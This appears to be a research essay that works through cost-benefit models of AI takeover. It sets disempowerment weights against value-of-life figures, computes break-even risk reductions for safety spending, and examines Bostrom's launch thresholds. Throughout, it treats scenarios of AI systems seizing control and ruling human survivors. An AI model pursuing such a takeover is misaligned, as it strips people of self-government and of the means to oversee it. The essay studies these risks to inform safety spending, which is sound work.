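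Shulman and Thornley count deaths in catastrophes that kill at least five people in nine. At that death share the correction is 1.24, which would raise their undiscounted benefit from $1.27 trillion to about $1.58 trillion. That is too high, because it also applies the correction to nuclear wars and pandemics, whose survivors would suffer in other ways but would not live under AI rule. The original count assigns zero cost to a takeover that kills fewer than 5 billion people, so an analyst has to add that cost separately instead of multiplying. If the same package also cut the risk of a bloodless takeover by 0.05 percentage points, a *w* of 0.14 would add 0.0005 × 0.14 × 330 million × $7 million, or about $160 billion.

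Both errors can occur in one model. *The Economics of p(doom)* defines doom as human extinction or permanent disempowerment, but its welfare calculations treat doom as death, with a value of zero. One of its illustrative scenarios gives a 50 percent chance each that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, and that its goals conflict with human ones from the start. If the goals do not conflict at first, there is a 50 percent chance that the AI later proves unable to correct them. The probability of doom is then 0.5³ + 0.5⁴, or about 19 percent. With *d* at 0.5 and *w* at 0.3, that is equivalent to a 12 percent chance of universal death.

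The same scenario includes a 6 percent chance of a takeover that goes well, with explosive growth and no extinction. People in that future can no longer interfere with the AI system's decisions, so they have lost political power as completely as the survivors of a bad takeover. Because the model measures welfare by consumption, it counts this outcome as a gain and subtracts nothing for the loss of self-government. The outcome may still be a net gain once that loss is included.

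### What a $400 billion programme would have to achieve

Suppose a programme costs $400 billion, the upper limit for Shulman and Thornley's package, and does nothing except make a takeover less likely. If a takeover would kill everyone, the smallest cut in its probability that makes the programme worth its cost to 330 million Americans, at $7 million per statistical life, is:

**$400 billion / (330 million × $7 million) = 0.017 percentage points**

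That is about 1 chance in 5,800. If some people would survive, the break-even cut is 0.017 points divided by the bracket. The table gives it in percentage points, without discounting:

| Disempowerment weight | Nobody dies | 10 percent die | Half die | 89 percent die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.077 | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| 0.30 | 0.058 | 0.047 | 0.027 | 0.019 |
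| 0.37 | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.019 |

The weight of 0.04 comes from a survey of people in Chinese cities and represents here a public that places little value on political power. For such a public, the programme would be worth its cost only if it made a bloodless takeover at least 0.43 percentage points less likely. That is 25 times the reduction that would justify the programme if the takeover killed everyone.

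Cutting the risk of takeover by 0.5 percentage points would be enough to break even in every case in the table. A cut of 0.1 points would be enough in all but three cases, which have few or no deaths and a low weight. Shulman and Thornley give 0.5 as their preferred estimate and 0.1 as their cautious one, but both are for their whole package, which also covers nuclear war and pandemics, so a programme aimed at AI alone might achieve less. Discounting the benefits over ten years at 7 percent, as they do, would nearly double every figure in the table.

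The AI portion of the package costs up to $10 billion, which divides every break-even figure by 40. Even with no deaths and a weight of 0.04, the spending would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of takeover by 0.011 percentage points, or about 1 chance in 9,200. People whose valuations of self-government differ ninefold could therefore agree on this budget if they thought safety research would reduce the risk by at least that much.

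The table also contains a trap. It keeps *w* fixed, but the survey weights came from dividing a sum of money by a VSL of $10 million. The highest American estimate was a loss of $3.65 million, which is 0.37 of $10 million but 0.52 of $7 million. When nobody dies, the official value of a life should drop out of the calculation altogether:

**$400 billion / (330 million × $3.65 million) = 0.033 percentage points**

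This hurdle is lower than the 0.047 in the table. For the estimate of 0.14, a loss of about $1.4 million, the hurdle falls from 0.12 to 0.087 points, so a programme that achieved 0.1 would now pass. An analyst who picks a low VSL to be cautious about deaths should not also cut the price of lost freedom.

### How much of national income to spend

Jones's rough rule gives 1.8 percent of GDP for a 1 percent risk of extinction. If the 1 percent is instead the probability of a takeover that kills half of humanity, and *w* is 0.3, the figure falls to 1.8 × 0.65 = 1.2 percent. If the 1 percent is each person's chance of being killed in such a takeover, the probability of takeover is 2 percent, and the figure rises to 1.8 × 1.3 = 2.3 percent. The published 1.8 percent is therefore about 50 percent too high in the first case and about 23 percent too low in the second.

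The full model reacts more sharply. Jones gives a test for when a society should spend nothing: multiply the effectiveness of a decade of spending by the value of the lives it could save, measured in years of GDP per person. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar costs more than it gains. With the baseline inputs the product is 3 by Jones's rounded formula and 4.2 by the exact one. Multiplying 4.2 by the bracket shows that spending stops being worthwhile once the bracket falls below about 0.24. Solving the model again for a 1 percent probability of takeover gives these shares of GDP:

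| If a takeover happens | Bracket | Rough rule | Full model, each year for a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 1 | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Half die, *w* = 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.2% | 11.2% |
| Nobody dies, *w* = 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.67% | 5.0% |
| Nobody dies, *w* = 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.25% | 0 |
| Nobody dies, *w* = 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07% | 0 |

The rough rule never reaches zero because it assumes that a 1 percent rise in spending always removes the same share of the risk. In the full model, that share is smaller when the budget is smaller, so a small budget removes almost none of the risk.

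Even with a low weight, a bloodless takeover could justify substantial spending, because it may be much more likely than extinction. If its probability were 5 percent and *w* were still 0.14, the recommended spending under the full model would be 12 percent of GDP a year. Five percent is one of the median answers that AI researchers gave for extinction and severe disempowerment combined. Assigning all of that probability to bloodless takeover would be odd, but the example shows that a smaller loss can justify as much spending as a total one if it is sufficiently more likely.

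Jones also uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a comparison. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP responding to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people. At a *w* of 0.14, a 2.1 percent chance of a bloodless takeover is an equal expected loss (0.3 / 0.14). The Covid response is weak evidence of what people would pay to prevent a takeover. Jones sees little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount, and much of the cost came from people limiting their own activity, which would not protect anyone from a takeover.

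### Launching superintelligence when people might survive a takeover

Bostrom's simplest rule compares 40 more years of ordinary life with a gamble on 1,400. To add survivors, let *x* be the probability that a launch ends in a takeover, and let *v* be the value of a survivor's remaining life, measured in years of life as it is today. If some people would die, *v* is the average over everyone, with the dead counted as zero. Launching then raises expected life-years if:

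**(1 − *x*) × 1,400 + *xv* > 40**

Rearranging gives the highest acceptable risk, 1,360 / (1,400 − *v*):

| Life after a takeover | *v* | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No better than death | 0 | 97% |
| 40 years, each as bad as a year now is good | −40 | 94% |
| 1,400 such years | −1,400 | 49% |
| Worth 40 years of ordinary life or more | 40+ | Any |

The last row corresponds to Bostrom's remark that people might tolerate misaligned superintelligence even if it were certain. The third row describes a risk that his models leave out. A commenter on Bostrom's post pointed out that medicine that could cure all disease and ageing would also make it possible to inflict fates far worse than death. Yet even a *v* of −1,400 leaves the acceptable risk at almost 50%, because a successful launch brings an equally long good life.

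Raising *v* from no better than death to as good as now moves the threshold by only three percentage points, because centuries of extra life far outweigh everything else. Discounting future years at 3 percent makes *v* matter much more. An ordinary remaining life is then worth 18.2 discounted years and a 1,400-year life only 32.6. If a takeover is no better than death, the highest acceptable risk is Bostrom's 44 percent. If survivors live out an ordinary lifespan with each year worth 14 percent less than now, it rises to 85 percent. If every year of that lifespan is as bad as a year now is good, it drops to 28 percent.

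Adding comfortable survivors therefore makes a launch look more attractive than it does when every takeover counts as death. It has the opposite effect on an analyst who entered only the probability of extinction. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of extinction, a 30 percent chance of a bloodless takeover and a 40 percent chance of success. Someone who enters 30 percent and treats everything else as success expects 0.7 × 32.6 = 22.8 discounted years, more than the 18.2 without a launch, and goes ahead. With survivors at the same 14 percent loss, worth 15.6 years each, the sum is:

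**0.4 × 32.6 + 0.3 × 15.6 = 17.7**

This is just short of 18.2, so the launch fails. It would pass if the survivors' loss were below about 5 percent, which is less than any of the American survey estimates.

Haggstrom's objection about neglected preferences also applies to *v*. Another commenter on the post said ordinary people may want the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and wrote that he would not endorse his paper's stance as a complete view. An analyst could include these preferences in *v* by asking people today how many years of ordinary life would be as good to them as their life after a takeover. Someone who would rather have 21 ordinary years than 1,400 pleasant ones under AI rule has a *v* below 21, however content they might become.

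The answer also depends on age. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have less to lose from an early launch. They also have less to lose from a takeover. If AI rulers would give each person a life worth 30 ordinary years, a 75-year-old with 12 years left would gain even if a takeover were certain, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left would lose half the value of their remaining life.

### The alternative to a takeover

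A loss is a difference between two lives, and *w* depends on which life the survivor would have had instead. The surveys compared societies much like today's, so their weights measure a takeover against life as it is. People who kept control of superintelligence might have had far more than that. The table uses the same 14 percent loss of quality and shows *w* with future years discounted at 3 percent:

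| A survivor's life under AI rule | Compared with an ordinary life | Compared with 1,400 years under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lifespan | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| 1,400 years | −0.54 | 0.25 |

If AI rule lasted an ordinary lifetime and was otherwise comfortable, a survivor would lose little compared with life today, but almost a full VSL (0.93) compared with the life they might have had under human control. That loss rises to 1.7 VSLs at 1.5 percent, Bostrom's low discount rate. If life under human control were also twice as good as life today, the loss would be 2.7 VSLs even at 3 percent. Without any discounting, the loss is 34 VSLs, because the survivor misses more than 1,360 years of life.

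The choice of what to compare a takeover with can reverse a decision. Suppose a takeover kills no one and the rulers let people live for 1,400 years. Compared with ordinary life, *w* is −0.54, so a programme that prevented the takeover would harm the people it was meant to protect, and no cut in risk could justify its cost. If the same takeover is instead compared with an equally long life under human control, *w* is 0.25, and the $400 billion programme breaks even if it cuts the probability of takeover by 0.069 points.

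The right comparison depends on how the programme would prevent the takeover. A permanent ban on superintelligence would leave people with roughly the lives they expect now, so the first column applies. Technical research that let people build superintelligence and keep control of it might bring the long life, so the second column applies. Most policies have some chance of leading to either outcome. In the example, preventing the takeover benefits people on average only if the chance of a long life under human control is then more than about 68 percent.

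Jones uses official values for ordinary lives, as do Shulman and Thornley. Jones calls $10 million conservative because it ignores any benefits from AI, and lets the value rise as high as $15 million in the simulations, partly to allow for longer lives. An analyst who measures survivors' losses against a 1,400-year life has to value deaths against that life too. At a 3 percent discount rate, someone killed in a takeover would lose about 1.8 times the present VSL. Counting each death as 1 VSL while measuring survivors against the longer life could make survival look worse than death when it was not.

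Multiplying the VSL by extra centuries is also questionable, because the VSL is based on the choices of people who expected to live to about 80. Nobody has observed what they would pay with 1,400 years at stake. Bostrom allows for diminishing returns with a curve based on health economics. Without discounting, that curve makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times.

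A future without a takeover could be better or worse than today. Christiano's 2023 forecasts implied roughly a 12 percent chance of mass death even if AI systems never took over. With *d* at 0.5 and *w* at 0.3, subtracting those deaths lowers the benefit of preventing a takeover from 0.65 to about 0.53 of a VSL per person and raises the programme's break-even cut from 0.027 to 0.033 points.

### Which input matters most

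Greenblatt writes in his Redwood Research notes that, on typical worldviews, whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 percent of people should not change anyone's actions much. That is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about the far future, because humanity would lose control of it either way. It is less reasonable for someone who counts only people now alive. At a *w* of 0.14, going from 25 to 90 percent raises the bracket from 0.36 to 0.91, so preventing a takeover becomes worth 2.6 times as much.

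When *d* is larger than *w*, a change in *d* matters more than an equal change in *w*. If half of humanity would die, raising *w* across the full range of survey weights, from 0.04 to 0.37, lowers the break-even cut only from 0.033 to 0.025 points. If nobody would die, the same increase lowers it by a factor of nine. Research on what people would pay to keep self-government is therefore most useful to those who expect a takeover to kill almost no one, while those who expect mass death would learn more from a better estimate of *d*.

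The comparison life can matter more than either. In the example, changing it alone moved *w* from −0.54 to 0.25 and turned a harmful programme into a worthwhile one. The risk of such a reversal is greatest when few people die. If half of humanity died, the takeover would be a benefit overall only if the survivors gained more on average than the dead lost.

None of these inputs measures how much spending would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley's cautious and preferred estimates of the reduction from their package differ fivefold. When the comparison is ordinary life, the American survey range for *w* changes the value of preventing a takeover by a factor of at most 2.6, even if the takeover would kill no one.
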